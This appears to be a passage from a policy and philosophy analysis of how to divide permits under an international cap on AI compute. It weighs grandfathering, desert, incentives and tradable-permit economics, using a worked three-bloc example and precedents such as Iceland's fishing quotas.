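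Knight's argument can support a claim across borders. Brown's cannot, because it depends on which government led the owner to expect something. Knight's depends on who would suffer and how much, and on his cosmopolitan view a Kenyan must give an American's loss as much weight as another American would. But a Kenyan's loss counts equally, and Knight expects the claims of poor countries to outweigh those of rich high emitters almost every time they compete. He thinks moderate grandfathering matters most among rich countries. By his figures, an emissions limit of 6 tonnes per person would require cuts of a third in Germany and two-thirds in Australia, although Germans and Australians are about equally well off.

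For compute, the argument might then favour the United States over Germany or Japan, but it would barely help the United States against most members of Bloc C. The argument is also stronger when a quick reduction would hurt more people. Suburbs and power stations took decades to build, whereas most AI chips are less than a year old, so fewer people have had time to arrange their lives around them. If a social media company chose its advertisements less carefully, its shareholders would notice more than its users. Hospitals that had stopped training staff to work without AI would have a much stronger case for keeping their compute.

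Ownership is a poor guide to this kind of dependence. A German hospital may run its software on chips owned by an American company. If a cap stopped those chips, the hospital and its patients would suffer part of the loss, so under Knight's reasoning their dependence would count in Germany's favour. Epoch AI's figures assign compute to its owner, so they don't measure how much each country's people rely on it. Allocating permits by existing holdings would give Bloc A credit for the dependence of people in the other two blocs.

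If tradable permits keep the chips running, the only change for the hospital may be a higher price. Bloc A would then lose mainly the money it spent on permits. Knight accepts that buying permits leaves a high emitter worse off, but under his own principles a rich bloc's financial loss ranks below the needs of poor people.

Knight also objects to measuring past use in a single base year, because a cold country might have had an unusually warm winter that year. He prefers to use people's average yearly emissions over their lifetimes. The nearest equivalent for chips would be each country's average share of compute over several years, which would also make last-minute buying less worthwhile. But this average would include years when hardly anyone depended on AI, so it would measure present need only roughly.

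### A temporary rule that became permanent

Two Icelandic fishermen tested whether a government may give existing users a permanent advantage. In the 1980s Iceland limited catches and gave boats quotas based on their catches in the three years to October 1983. A 1990 law made the quotas permanent and let holders sell or lease them. The fishermen, Erlingur Haraldsson and Örn Sveinsson, applied for quotas, but the authorities turned them down. They went fishing anyway in a boat without a quota, and Iceland's Supreme Court ruled against them, the news site IceNews reported.

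The two men took their complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts who hear complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. On 24 October 2007, the committee found that Iceland had discriminated against them, according to its *Follow Up of the Human Rights Committee on Individual Communications* (2008).

The committee objected to the permanence of the quotas, not to quotas in general, and it accepted that past catches might have been a reasonable basis for dividing them temporarily. Icelandic law described the fish stocks as the common property of the nation, but the 1990 law had turned a right to use them into the private property of the first holders. Holders who no longer used their quotas could sell or lease them at market prices instead of returning them to the state for others to use. The committee thought Iceland had not shown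 this privilege to be reasonable, and asked it to compensate the fishermen and review the system.

The decision, *Haraldsson and Sveinsson v. Iceland*, has limited authority. It was not legally binding, several members of the UN Human Rights Committee dissented, and the committee still listed its dialogue with Iceland as open in 2008. One commentator told Inter Press Service that the opinion might also affect other quota systems, such as those for emissions. But the case concerned how one state treated people under its own laws, so it offers little guidance on how states should divide a world total. Also, no law describes permitted compute as the common property of a nation.

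The fishermen's case is more relevant to what a government does with its national quota. Suppose the American government gave Amazon and Google permanent, saleable permits because of the chips they held in 2026, and required a company founded in 2030 to buy permits from them. The new company would be in much the same position as the two fishermen. It could not complain to the committee, because the United States has not agreed to let the committee hear individual complaints, but it could make the same argument within the United States. The argument would be stronger if the treaty or national law declared the permitted total a shared resource.

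### Moving from holdings to population

A timetable can give existing users time to adjust without letting them keep their present shares permanently. The Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group, proposed one for emissions, called Contraction and Convergence. Each country starts from its present share, and the shares change at a steady rate until everyone in the world has an equal entitlement on an agreed date. Knight counts this as moderate grandfathering, because high emitters receive more during the transition but lose their advantage by the end.

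Suppose the parties to the compute treaty choose a five-year move. Bloc A's share falls from 75 to 4 per cent, or by 14.2 percentage points a year, and is 39.5 per cent halfway through. The total stays at 80 units throughout:

| Years since the start | Bloc A's share | Bloc A's permits | Bloc B's permits | Bloc C's permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 60 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 60.8% | 48.6 | 12.3 | 19 |
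| 2 | 46.6% | 37.3 | 12.6 | 30.1 |
| 3 | 32.4% | 25.9 | 13 | 41.1 |
| 4 | 18.2% | 14.6 | 13.3 | 52.2 |
| 5 | 4% | 3.2 | 13.6 | 63.2 |

This timetable is generous to Bloc A. Over the first five yearly allocations, Bloc A would receive about 170 more permits than under an immediate division by population, worth about 341 at 2 each. If all 75 of Bloc A's chips were new, would have lasted five years and became worthless when the treaty began, their owners would lose 225, at 0.6 a year per chip. A three-year transition, worth about 227 to Bloc A, would cover even that extreme loss.

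A longer transition would need a justification other than the cost of chips. Datacentre buildings and power lines last much longer than chips, and hospitals may need years to retrain staff. Bloc C might also want time to build datacentres if it did not want to sell most of its permits. But Bloc A's owners could not justify a longer transition by pointing to chips they bought after the timetable became public, since they would have known how many permits to expect.

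The parties could instead ease the change by letting all 100 units run for another year or two. That would spare the owners of the 20 units that the cap would idle, but it would expose everyone to the risk that the cap is meant to prevent. Meyer and Sanklecha's condition that the solution still be effective counts against this delay if the danger is urgent, but not against a gradual change in shares, which keeps the total at 80.

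A published timetable also creates new expectations. Bloc C's governments might borrow to build datacentres and power stations because the treaty promises them 52 permits after four years and 63 after five. If Bloc A then insisted on keeping its third-year share, Bloc C would lose by having relied on the rules. On Brown's account, Bloc C's claim would be stronger than the one Bloc A's owners began with, because it would rest on an explicit promise from the governments that made the treaty.

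## What the builders of fabs and datacentres deserve

A legitimate expectation protects people who relied on the old rules, whether or not they did anything to earn what they have. The companies that built the world's fabs and datacentres can also argue that they deserve most of the permits under a cap, because they risked their money and made machines that did not exist before. Philosophers call this a claim of desert.

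### Deserving something and being entitled to it

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the usual formula: S deserves M in virtue of B. A student (S) deserves a high grade (M) because she wrote a good essay (B). In the builders' case, S might be Amazon, M a number of permits, and B the fact that Amazon built datacentres. People can accept one part of such a claim and dispute another, for example by agreeing that Amazon deserves something for its datacentres but denying that it deserves permits.

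The philosopher Joel Feinberg set the terms of the modern debate in his essay "Justice and Personal Desert". Grant Babcock, a former editor at Libertarianism.org, explains Feinberg's distinction between desert and entitlement with an American presidential election. A candidate becomes entitled to the office by winning a majority of the electoral votes, but deserves it only if she is honest and intelligent and has a good programme. A runner who falls injured just before the finish may deserve the medal, but whoever crosses the line first is entitled to it. Feinberg thought that entitlement usually prevails in such conflicts, and that desert is always a reason to give someone something, but not always a conclusive one.

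Builders can argue that they deserve permits even while states are still negotiating a treaty and nobody is entitled to one, because what people deserve doesn't depend on existing rules. It depends on what they have already done. If a government rewards builders to encourage more building, that is an incentive, which can be sensible whether or not they deserve it.

The British political philosopher David Miller is one of the few academics who defend desert as a principle for distributing wealth. In *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert*, he says that people deserve credit for a result only if they meant to produce it and did so through their own powers, not by a fluke. The builders easily pass this test, since they build fabs intentionally.

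### The case for the builders

Companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on datacentres worldwide in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, with about two-thirds of it coming from America's biggest technology companies. In January 2026 the chipmaker TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion that year. If the builders had kept their money in government bonds, there would be far less compute to divide. It seems unfair to give them the same share as people who risked nothing.

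Building fabs is risky. In 2018 the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries stopped developing chips as advanced as TSMC's because of the cost. The returns on successful fabs also overstate what investors earn overall, because they leave out the failures. Suppose an investor puts 100 into each of two fabs and one returns nothing. The other must return 220, more than double what she put into it, for her to make 10 per cent overall.

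Many people share the intuition behind this case. *In defense of desert* (Miller 2021) describes an experiment in which people imagined running a warehouse and divided money, food or medicine between two workers, knowing how much each needed and how well each had performed. Even when the good was medicine and a flood had caused an emergency, about 15 per cent divided it by performance alone, and another 30 per cent gave weight to both performance and need. Dividing goods between two imaginary workers is very different from dividing compute between states, but negotiators who ignored desert completely would probably find their treaty hard to defend to voters in Bloc A.

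Turning the intuition into a number is much harder. Miller points out that desert can justify unequal rewards without determining how large they should be. In the worked example, desert might justify giving Bloc A more than the 3.2 permits it would get by population, but it doesn't determine whether Bloc A should get 10 or 60. A rule that made permits proportional to what each party did would need a way to measure that, and measuring effort can give a different answer from measuring results.

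Miller illustrates the difference between rewarding effort and rewarding results with two people who try equally hard to rescue a cat from a tree. The agile one succeeds and the clumsy one fails. The philosopher Jerry Cohen insisted that the owner should thank them equally, but Miller disagreed. Similarly, suppose a Chinese firm spends as much as TSMC but makes chips that are half as fast, because export controls stop it from buying the best machines. It deserves half as many permits as TSMC if desert depends on results, but the same number if desert depends on effort. Grandfathering by computing power rewards results, a choice that still needs to be justified.

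### Public money

Taxpayers paid part of the cost of these fabs and datacentres. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories. The Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for three fabs in Arizona, which the company expected to cost more than $65 billion. A separate tax credit covered 25 per cent of qualifying investment, which would be worth about $16 billion to TSMC if all its spending qualified. Together the award and the credit would cover about a third of the cost. Datacentres usually get less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that typical state tax breaks are worth $338 million to a 100-megawatt American datacentre with a lifetime value of about $10 billion.

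Taiwan's government did much more for TSMC. Morris Chang, who founded the company in 1987, asked Intel and Texas Instruments to invest, but both declined. The government put up 48 per cent of the starting capital. The Dutch company Philips contributed $58 million and some of its technology for a 27.5 per cent stake, and officials pressed wealthy Taiwanese families to supply most of the rest. If bearing the risk makes the builders deserving, Taiwan's taxpayers have one of the best claims.

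American government laboratories also did much of the early work on extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. When federal funding ended in the 1990s, a group of companies led by Intel agreed to pay the laboratories about $250 million to continue. The Dutch firm ASML joined later and says it spent more than €6 billion of its own money on development. It is now the only company that sells the machines. Companies therefore paid for most of the later development, after public money had paid for some of the riskiest early research.

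The builders can reply that a subsidy entitles a government only to what the contract specifies. Taiwan's government received shares in TSMC that have since become very valuable, and it still owns about 6 per cent of the company. The Commerce Department required companies that received more than $150 million under the CHIPS Act to share part of any unexpectedly high returns, up to 75 per cent of the grant. In 2025 the American government also took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, largely in return for grants that it had promised but not yet paid. Governments evidently know how to bargain for a share of the profits, so when they don't ask for one, they have presumably settled for the jobs, the tax revenue and a secure supply of chips.

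The argument that payment in full ends a claim is a good reply to a taxpayer who wants a share of TSMC's ordinary profits. But it is about entitlement, and it applies equally to the builders. Neither a grant agreement nor an invoice from Nvidia gave anyone a claim to compute permits. If payment in full ends the claims of taxpayers and suppliers, the money that customers have paid the cloud companies should end those companies' claims too. Builders who appeal to desert because they have no contract for permits can't dismiss taxpayers for lacking one.

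### Accident of place

A company's success also depends on where it builds. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a datacentre takes about 22 months to go from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Much of the difference comes from electricity grids and permits. OpenAI switched on the first part of its datacentre in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years after buying the land to open a smaller one in Mumbai.

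These differences have a modest effect on a datacentre's value. In the study's financial model, an 18-month delay, roughly the gap between the United States and Germany, costs an American datacentre $877 million, or about 9 per cent of its lifetime value. Land and labour matter less than delay, because most of the money goes on computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere. So location doesn't explain most of the gap between a German cloud company and Amazon.

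But the model covers only ten countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America, and in all ten a company can usually buy chips and eventually find enough power. A Chinese firm can't legally buy many of the best chips, and a Malawian firm may have no reliable grid to connect to. For them, location can decide whether they build at all. Much can also depend on events that no builder controls. In the model's baseline the Emirates are the best place to build, but they would fall to sixth if the war with Iran lasted long enough to delay construction by a year and raise costs.

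Someone in the United States might reply that quick approval is an achievement. Texas chose rules that let companies build quickly, and other places could do the same. In the study, India would rise from fifth place to second if it built a year faster. But then much of the credit goes to Texan voters and officials, or to the diplomats who negotiated America's alliances, and the company that moved there deserves credit only for choosing its site well.

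John Rawls thought luck goes much deeper than this. He wrote that "no one deserves his place in the distribution of native endowments", meaning inborn talents, and that nobody deserves the family or social position they are born into. Even the character that lets someone work hard depends a great deal on upbringing. If nobody deserves these advantages, Rawls doubted that anyone could deserve the larger income that comes from them. Being born in California rather than Malawi seems a clear example of an undeserved advantage.

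Miller accepts that we don't deserve our talents, but says Rawls's argument also assumes that a person can deserve something because of X only if they deserve X. We don't ordinarily judge what people deserve that way. Miller says that Usain Bolt deserved his gold medal for the 100 metres, and nobody needs to work out how much of his speed came from good genes. According to Babcock, the philosopher David Schmidtz goes further and argues that people can come to deserve an opportunity by using it well. On his view, it may be too soon to say whether America's cloud companies deserve their advantages, because that depends on what they do with them.

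Essential Scholars (2023) explains Robert Nozick's reply that what matters is whether people are entitled to what they hold, not whether they deserve it. Someone born stronger than his neighbour doesn't deserve his strength, but having it violates nobody's rights, and he may keep what he fairly earns with it. Likewise, a company doesn't have to deserve the Texan power grid to own the datacentre it built there.

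Like Locke's argument, this reply supports the builders' right to their chips but not a claim to permits. Nozick also rejected any scheme that distributes goods by a pattern such as merit or effort, so builders who rely on him can't also ask the treaty parties to hand out permits as a reward.

Rawls replaced desert with legitimate expectations under just rules. This doesn't help the negotiators choose the rules, so they would need some other principle, such as equality or need. Miller objects that Rawls's account loses part of what people mean by desert, because we can say that nurses deserve better pay without first asking what the pay rules promise them. We use desert to criticise rules as well as to apply them, and the builders are using it to criticise a rule when they object to equal shares.

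### Inherited knowledge

Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly argue in their 2008 book *Unjust Deserts* that most modern wealth comes from knowledge inherited from earlier generations. They draw on the economist Robert Solow, who attributed about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949 to technical change rather than added capital. Solow's "technical change" covered all growth not accounted for by capital and hours of work, so it included new inventions as well as inherited ones. Chips fit the argument especially well because their makers depend on quantum physics, the transistor and decades of published research.

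The economist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, put a figure on this inheritance in *A Basic Income for All*. He argues that the enormous gap between average incomes in rich and poor countries must come from rich countries having more resources per person, since laziness doesn't explain it. The most important of these resources is "social capital", by which he means stored knowledge and the ability to organise and govern. He concludes that social capital can hardly produce less than about 90 per cent of income in the United States or north-western Europe. On moral grounds this could justify a flat income tax of 90 per cent, but Simon thought that 70 per cent would be enough, and would still leave earners with about three times what, by his rough guess, they had earned themselves.

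If the same proportion held for chips, the builders of Bloc A's 75 units could take credit for 7.5 of them, but the calculation is flawed. People might well lose 90 per cent of their income without social capital, as Simon argues, but they would have lost close to 100 per cent if nobody had worked or invested. When several things are all necessary for a result, the losses from removing each one add up to more than the whole, so we can't use those losses to divide the credit. Simon's argument shows that the builders relied on social capital, but not that they deserve credit for only a tenth of the chips.

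The builders can also point out that everyone inherited the same physics, but few people built a fab. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Boylan in which one person receives a puzzle that is 80 per cent complete and finishes it, while another starts from nothing and completes 80 per cent. People tend to credit the first person with solving the puzzle, although the second did four times as much. This counts against a builder who claims credit for the whole puzzle. But if a hundred people had received the same part-finished puzzle and only one had finished it, that person would deserve something the others didn't.

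How much the others are to blame for not finishing depends on whether they had the same chance. Intel and Texas Instruments had it when they turned Chang down, but a Kenyan engineer with the same textbooks and no investors did not. Simon's own definition of social capital includes organisational skill and membership of privileged networks, which spread much more slowly than published physics.

It is also unclear who the heirs are. Simon proposed sharing income among the inhabitants of one country and set aside questions of justice between nations. If American society owns the inheritance, his argument would justify moving permits from Amazon to other Americans but giving nothing extra to Bloc C. If all of humanity owns it, the argument supports something closer to equal shares. Shared ownership by humanity is more plausible for physics than for the American legal system. Simon noted that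 rich countries could help poor ones more cheaply by exporting know-how than by transferring resources. But teaching more countries to make advanced chips could make a safety cap harder to enforce, so money might be a better way to share the inheritance.

The writing that developers train models on is a more specific inheritance, and most of the people who wrote it are alive and unpaid, so the reply that suppliers have already been paid doesn't apply to them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over about 500,000 books, but the settlement covered pirated copies, and the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. Writers may still deserve payment that the law doesn't require. But the writers' claim would be on the models, not the chips, and it wouldn't produce equal shares, since people who write in English and have good internet access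 have supplied far more than an equal share of the text.

### Who would deserve a national quota

Under Plan A, and probably under most treaties, permits would go to countries. But countries did not build the chips, at least not on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* reports wide agreement that a person can deserve something only because of a fact about that person. On most accounts groups can deserve things too, but presumably under the same condition. So the skill of Taiwanese engineers can't make the American government deserve permits. And apart from paying taxes, an American nurse has done little more than a Kenyan nurse to build Nvidia's chips.

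Each of the possible claimants would lead to a different map:

| Who deserves the permits | For what | What they have already received | Which countries would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Designing, making and installing chips | Revenue from customers | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea |
| Investors | Risking their savings | Dividends and higher share prices | Wherever the shareholders live |
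| Workers | Skill and effort | Wages, and shares for some | Wherever they work, or come from |
| States | Subsidies, schools, grids and security | Taxes, and sometimes shares | Countries that spent most |

Investors have the clearest claim to reward for risk, but their nationality has little to do with where the chips are. Foreigners own more than 70 per cent of TSMC. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, although Norway has less than 0.1 per cent of the world's people. A quota based on investment would therefore reward Norwegians partly for oil found in the 1960s, which people who say that the builders earned their share are unlikely to mean.

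Workers are most directly responsible for the machines, and many of them are migrants. If their labour earns permits, some of the credit for a Californian chip design might belong to India, where the designer went to school, or to the designer herself. Miller notes that there is no fixed sum that a worker deserves, and we have to compare her work and pay with those of many others. That is difficult even within one company, and no treaty body could do it for every engineer, electrician and cleaner in the world's supply chains.

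Taiwan is the clearest example of the difference between desert and grandfathering, which gives permits to those who already hold chips. Taiwan makes almost all the leading AI chips but hosts and owns few of them, so grandfathering would give it very little, while its people would be among the main beneficiaries of a rule that rewarded building. Grandfathering mostly rewards buying. Buyers do contribute, since their orders pay for the fabs, but by that reasoning so do the customers who rent computing power from Amazon and the people who click on Google's advertisements.

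If a state receives permits on behalf of deserving companies, it should pass them on, and the rest of its citizens would have no claim to the proceeds. A government that argues for a large quota because its companies earned it, and then auctions the permits to pay for tax cuts, is giving the benefit to people other than those it said deserved it. It could justify the auction by saying that the whole nation contributed through schools, roads and research, but by the same reasoning Taiwan, the Netherlands and everyone else whose work or knowledge went into the chips would also have a claim.

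### What a chip earns and what a cap adds

The builders' best claim is to a return on their machines. In the worked example, a running unit brings in 3 a year, and 1 of that covers this return and every other cost. Even if the builders deserve the 1, it doesn't follow that they deserve the other 2.

Suppose a town has two bakeries, and the council closes one because of traffic. The price of bread triples. The remaining baker deserves to be paid for good bread, but her bread is no better than it was before the closure. Miller cites a similar point by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who doubted that what a person deserves could shrink merely because more people offered the same service. If he was right, it shouldn't grow merely because the law stops others from offering it. Miller also gives the "undeserved rents" of monopolists as an example of what a just economy would try to prevent.

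Feinberg's view of income leads to the same answer. He thought people can deserve income only as compensation for burdens, such as the unpleasantness of collecting rubbish. The builders' burdens were their costs and risk, and the 1 covers both. Feinberg's view is unusually strict, since it implies that a brilliant engineer deserves no more than a dull one who works under the same conditions. But a builder who prefers Miller's view, under which contribution counts, still has to show that the extra 2 reflects a contribution.

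An investor might say that she foresaw the shortage. A merchant who stores grain before a famine can deserve a good profit, because without her there would be less to eat. But if the treaty allows 80 units to run and the world already has 100, a company that buys extra chips before the cap adds nothing to the compute that anyone can use. If the cap were far above the existing stock, as in Plan A, new chips would add to the world's compute, and their builders would deserve credit for that. Even then, the builders would not have created the part of the price that comes from the limit on everyone else.

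Desert could still play a more modest part in a treaty. Miller points out that Rawls didn't want to support people who surf all day off Malibu without trying to work. Miller calls this a threshold version of desert, because everyone who makes some recognised contribution qualifies and nobody measures who contributed more. In a compute treaty, the contribution could be admitting inspectors and keeping to the limit. A country that hid a datacentre would lose its share, and the parties would divide the permits among the remaining countries by a rule other than desert.

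## Incentives to invest under a cap

An incentive argument justifies a reward only by what people will do to get it, whereas a claim of desert rests on what builders have already done. An heiress who has never worked may deserve no return on her money, but if a higher return would persuade her to pay for a power station that poor people need, that is a reason to offer it. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), G. A. Cohen notes that liberals who reject both desert and entitlement as defences of inequality often accept the incentive argument.

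The incentive argument does not justify rewarding builders for past work alone. Bloc A's 75 units exist whatever the treaty parties decide, so anyone who wants to reward their owners to encourage investment has to show that the reward will change what investors do next.

### Paying for chips that cannot run

In an ordinary market, high profits attract investors, companies build more, and prices come down. That is a good reason to let people who build datacentres make money. But under the example's cap, which already leaves 20 units idle, building more would only leave more chips idle. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes Plan A's prediction that permits, not hardware, will become "the expensive binding constraint".

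Rewards for owning chips could even make things worse by encouraging people to buy chips they never use. Suppose the parties recount holdings every year and share out the 80 permits in proportion. One more chip then brings its owner about 0.8 of a permit, worth 1.6 a year. If the chip costs 0.6 a year, as in the invented split of a unit's cost, buying one is profitable even if it is never plugged in. This would remain true until the world had about 267 chips, 187 of them idle.

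A government that left the treaty could switch on its idle chips. The researcher Tom Davidson sees a similar danger in letting compute grow under Plan A. The LessWrong reviewer quotes his warning that if the deal collapsed, the race to build more powerful AI would be much faster and more dangerous than it would have been without a deal. The reviewer doubts that speed is a major cause of the risk. But even if the danger is small, idle chips bring no benefits to make up for it.

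The usual argument for rewarding investors is much stronger when the cap leaves room to grow. Plan A would let production rise faster than the world's compute has grown recently, so somebody would have to build very quickly to fill the allowance. Even so, builders wouldn't need free permits. If the world had only 70 units of compute and 80 permits, nobody would pay for a permit, and chip owners would keep everything they earned above their costs. That would attract new builders until permits ran short. After that, a builder who paid 2 for a permit and sold the output for 3 would have 1 left, enough to cover her other costs, including a normal return on capital.

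### What a treaty still needs people to build

Chips wear out, so owners must keep investing even if the cap never rises. If chips last five years, they have to replace 16 of the 80 running units every year. They will do so if they expect to get permits at a tolerable price in later years. Power stations take much longer to pay for themselves, so their investors care even more about whether the cap will last, although they can usually sell the electricity to other customers if it doesn't.

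A cap makes efficiency more valuable, because a company that gets more out of each permit needs fewer of them. Bornstein and Bedi describe how export controls had a similar effect on DeepSeek. The Chinese company couldn't get the best chips, so it developed models that use only some of their parts for each task and compress what they hold in memory. Bornstein and Bedi see this as a success because they want AI to use less energy and smaller companies to be able to compete. A safety regulator would have mixed feelings, since better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model within the same limit. Chips that do the same arithmetic with less electricity don't have this drawback, so the parties could subsidise them more safely.

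Permits can also reward safety directly. Under Christoph's scheme, a developer that improved its safeguards enough to lower its risk multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8 would need 70 fewer permits for a run of 100 units. At the example's price of 2 per permit, it would save 140, so it would gain if the improvement cost less than that. But this works only if the independent evaluators are hard to fool, since a developer could save the same 140 by merely looking safer.

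Plan A also suggests a reward for makers of ordinary consumer chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments might have to act under the plan if production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its present level. One option is to cap ordinary chips but let companies make unlimited numbers of chips redesigned so that nobody can train AI on them. Manufacturers would then have a good reason to redesign their products, and governments wouldn't have to pay them.

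Hardware that lets inspectors check how a chip is being used is harder to encourage through prices. A tamper-proof meter mostly reassures other countries, so the chip's owner gains little from fitting one. The parties could pay engineers to design meters and refuse permits for chips without them. Some permitted uses will need help too, such as software that reads X-rays for clinics with almost no budget.

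Giving owners a free permit for every existing chip is a poor way to encourage them to install meters, improve safeguards or serve clinics, because they receive the permits whether or not they do these things.

### Who ends up running the chips

Under certain conditions, trade leads to the same final distribution of permits however the government first hands them out. Hahn and Stavins (2012) call this the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*. Present owners might argue that compute should go to the people who will use it best, and that they have shown they can. Under those conditions, though, permits could reach them through trade even if the government first gave the permits to others.

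The worked example needs a small change to show this, because owners of identical units have no reason to trade one kind for another. Suppose that 20 of the 100 units are older and use so much more electricity that running one costs 2 a year instead of 1. Bloc A has 17 of the older units, Bloc B has two and Bloc C has one. At a permit price of 2, running a newer unit covers all its costs, while running an older one loses money. The 80 permits therefore go to the 80 newer units, wherever they are:

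| | Newer units | Permits by existing holdings | Trade | Permits by population | Trade | Units run under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | 58 | 60 | Sells 2 | 3.2 | Buys 54.8 | 58 |
| Bloc B | 13 | 12 | Buys 1 | 13.6 | Sells 0.6 | 13 |
| Bloc C | 9 | 8 | Buys 1 | 63.2 | Sells 54.2 | 9 |

An owner who got her permit for free has the same reason to use it well as one who paid for it, because if she uses it to run an old unit, she gives up the 2 she could have sold it for.

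The two rules still have very different effects on wealth. Bloc A earns 4 a year from selling permits if permits follow holdings, and pays about 110 a year if they follow population. Hahn and Stavins think the property matters politically because it lets a government fix the cap and then leave the legislature to hand out allowances to win support, without increasing pollution or the total cost. Compute negotiators could use quotas the same way. But if Bloc A gets a large quota to persuade it to sign, its owners can't also claim that the world gets better computing in return.

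### When the first allocation matters

The property fails if someone controls enough permits to influence the price. Suppose the countries of Bloc C sold their permits together, as oil exporters sometimes try to do, and held back 10. If this raised the price of a unit's output from 3 to 3.5, a permit would sell for about 2.5. Bloc C would earn 110.5 from 44.2 permits instead of 108.4 from 54.2, and the world would lose the use of 10 units. More than 190 countries would struggle to hold such a cartel together. A large cloud company could more easily do something similar by refusing to sell spare permits to a start-up that threatened its business.

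Trading costs can also keep permits where they started. In the example, moving a permit from an older unit to a newer one saves 1 a year in electricity. If lawyers, brokers and inspectors cost 1.2 a year for each permit sold, no one would make that trade. The blocs would then run 60, 12 and 8 units if permits were allocated by holdings, but 56.4, 13.6 and 10 if they were allocated by population. Sellers and buyers would also spend about 64 a year on trading under the population rule. This is a reason to allocate by holdings, though a cheap, central exchange would remove most of these costs.

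Governments may also forbid sales to rivals, which is probably the most likely way for the property to fail. The United States already stops companies from selling many of the best chips to China, so it might not let them sell permits there either. If permits could not be sold between blocs, Bloc A would run 60 units under one rule and 3.2 under the other. The first allocation would then determine which governments had computing power for their armies and intelligence services, and no later payment could undo that.

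### Permits in proportion to use

The independence property also assumes that nobody can get more free permits by changing what they do. Output-based allocation drops this assumption on purpose. Bornstein and Bedi use it in their scheme, which covers the running of finished models and leaves training uncapped, the reverse of Christoph's. They think a limit on training would be unrealistic and would damage research. Their formula for a company's free allowances, which they borrow from carbon markets, is:

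A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, measured by the number of FLOP the company uses. B is a benchmark, the power an efficient company would need for each FLOP. C is an assistance factor, normally 1. A regulator can lower it to punish monopolistic conduct, for example, or raise it to reward clean energy.

Suppose two companies each do 100 units of computing and the benchmark is one allowance per unit, so each receives 100 allowances. The first has efficient machines and needs only 80, so it can sell 20. The second needs 120 and has to buy 20. Grandfathering would instead give each company a fixed fraction of what it used in some past period (0.8 in the worked example). Bornstein and Bedi report that grandfathering is less effective than benchmarking at encouraging companies to invest in energy-saving technology.

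In one proof that tradable computing rights reduce computing, a company that uses x FLOP suffers a loss in quality of 1/x^k, where k describes how quickly more computing improves the results, and each FLOP costs a. The company minimizes the sum of this loss and its computing cost by using (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) FLOP. If it could sell the right to use each FLOP for b, using one would cost it a + b, because it would give up the sale, and its best choice would fall to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, it would halve its computing from 1 to 0.5.

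However, the company's allocation is fixed in the proof, while under the formula it grows when the company uses more, so the free allowances subsidize use. If using a FLOP gives the company the right to use 0.9 of a FLOP in a later year, the company gets back 2.7 of the 3 it gave up. Ignoring the delay, using a FLOP costs it only 1.3, and it cuts its computing from 1 to about 0.88 instead of 0.5.

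Allocating allowances in proportion to computing output may be acceptable for a scheme about efficiency, but not for a safety cap, because the formula doesn't limit total output. If every company doubled its computing, the regulator would hand out twice as many allowances at the same benchmark. A safety regulator could scale all the allocations down to fit a fixed total, but companies would still run their machines harder to win a larger share of it.

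Bornstein and Bedi choose free allocation mainly because they fear that companies would otherwise move to countries without a cap, which they call "AI leakage". This is a serious worry for one country acting alone, but much less so for a treaty that covers nearly everywhere with large datacentres. They also think it would be unfair to give OpenAI the same number of allowances as Harvey AI, a smaller and newer company, because OpenAI might have to turn users away. If the market works, OpenAI could buy the allowances it lacked and keep its users. It would lose money, which may still be unfair, but the objection would then be about OpenAI's wealth rather than its ability to serve users.

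### Whether investors would trust the next promise

A better argument for rewarding investors applies even if the cap never rises. Once a company has built a datacentre, a government can take the gains from it and the datacentre will still be there. But investors who see this happen may expect it to happen again and refuse to pay for the replacement chips, power stations and safer hardware that the treaty needs.

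Even a small fear of rule changes can affect investment. If investors think there is a one in twenty chance each year that a new rule will wipe out a power station's value, they give that value only about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years. They would demand a much higher return, or build something else.

A single, explained change need not alarm investors in other industries, because they can look at the reason for it. If governments limit chips after finding that unlimited computing is dangerous, owners of solar farms have little cause to worry. A change made to punish an unpopular company or cover a budget shortfall would be much more alarming, since any government could find a similar excuse later. The parties could also reassure investors by compensating the owners of idle units.

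Investors would also lose less under equal shares than they might fear. Bloc A's owners would keep their chips and the profits they had already made. They would forgo the scarcity rent, the extra profit that comes from the cap limiting computing power, but they had never been promised it.

The parties can promise to decide only once how to divide the total compute, but they can't honestly promise to change the cap only once, because any limit may need revising as algorithms improve. They can also publish what evidence would lead them to raise or lower the cap. Investors could then plan for changes to the cap without worrying that each review would also reopen the question of who gets the permits.

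### Incentives and the worst off

Rawls rejected desert as a basis for income but accepted incentives. His difference principle allows inequalities that benefit the worst off. If talented people produce more when they earn more, and poor people gain as a result, the higher pay is just. He meant this for a single society, but treaty parties could also ask whether giving Bloc A a larger quota would leave the poorest people better off.

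For the most part, giving Bloc A a larger quota would produce nothing extra for others to share. Where the independence property holds, the same units run whether Bloc A gets 60 permits or 3.2. The larger quota also costs Bloc C about 110 a year. This is a problem for grandfathering even if Rawls is right about incentives.

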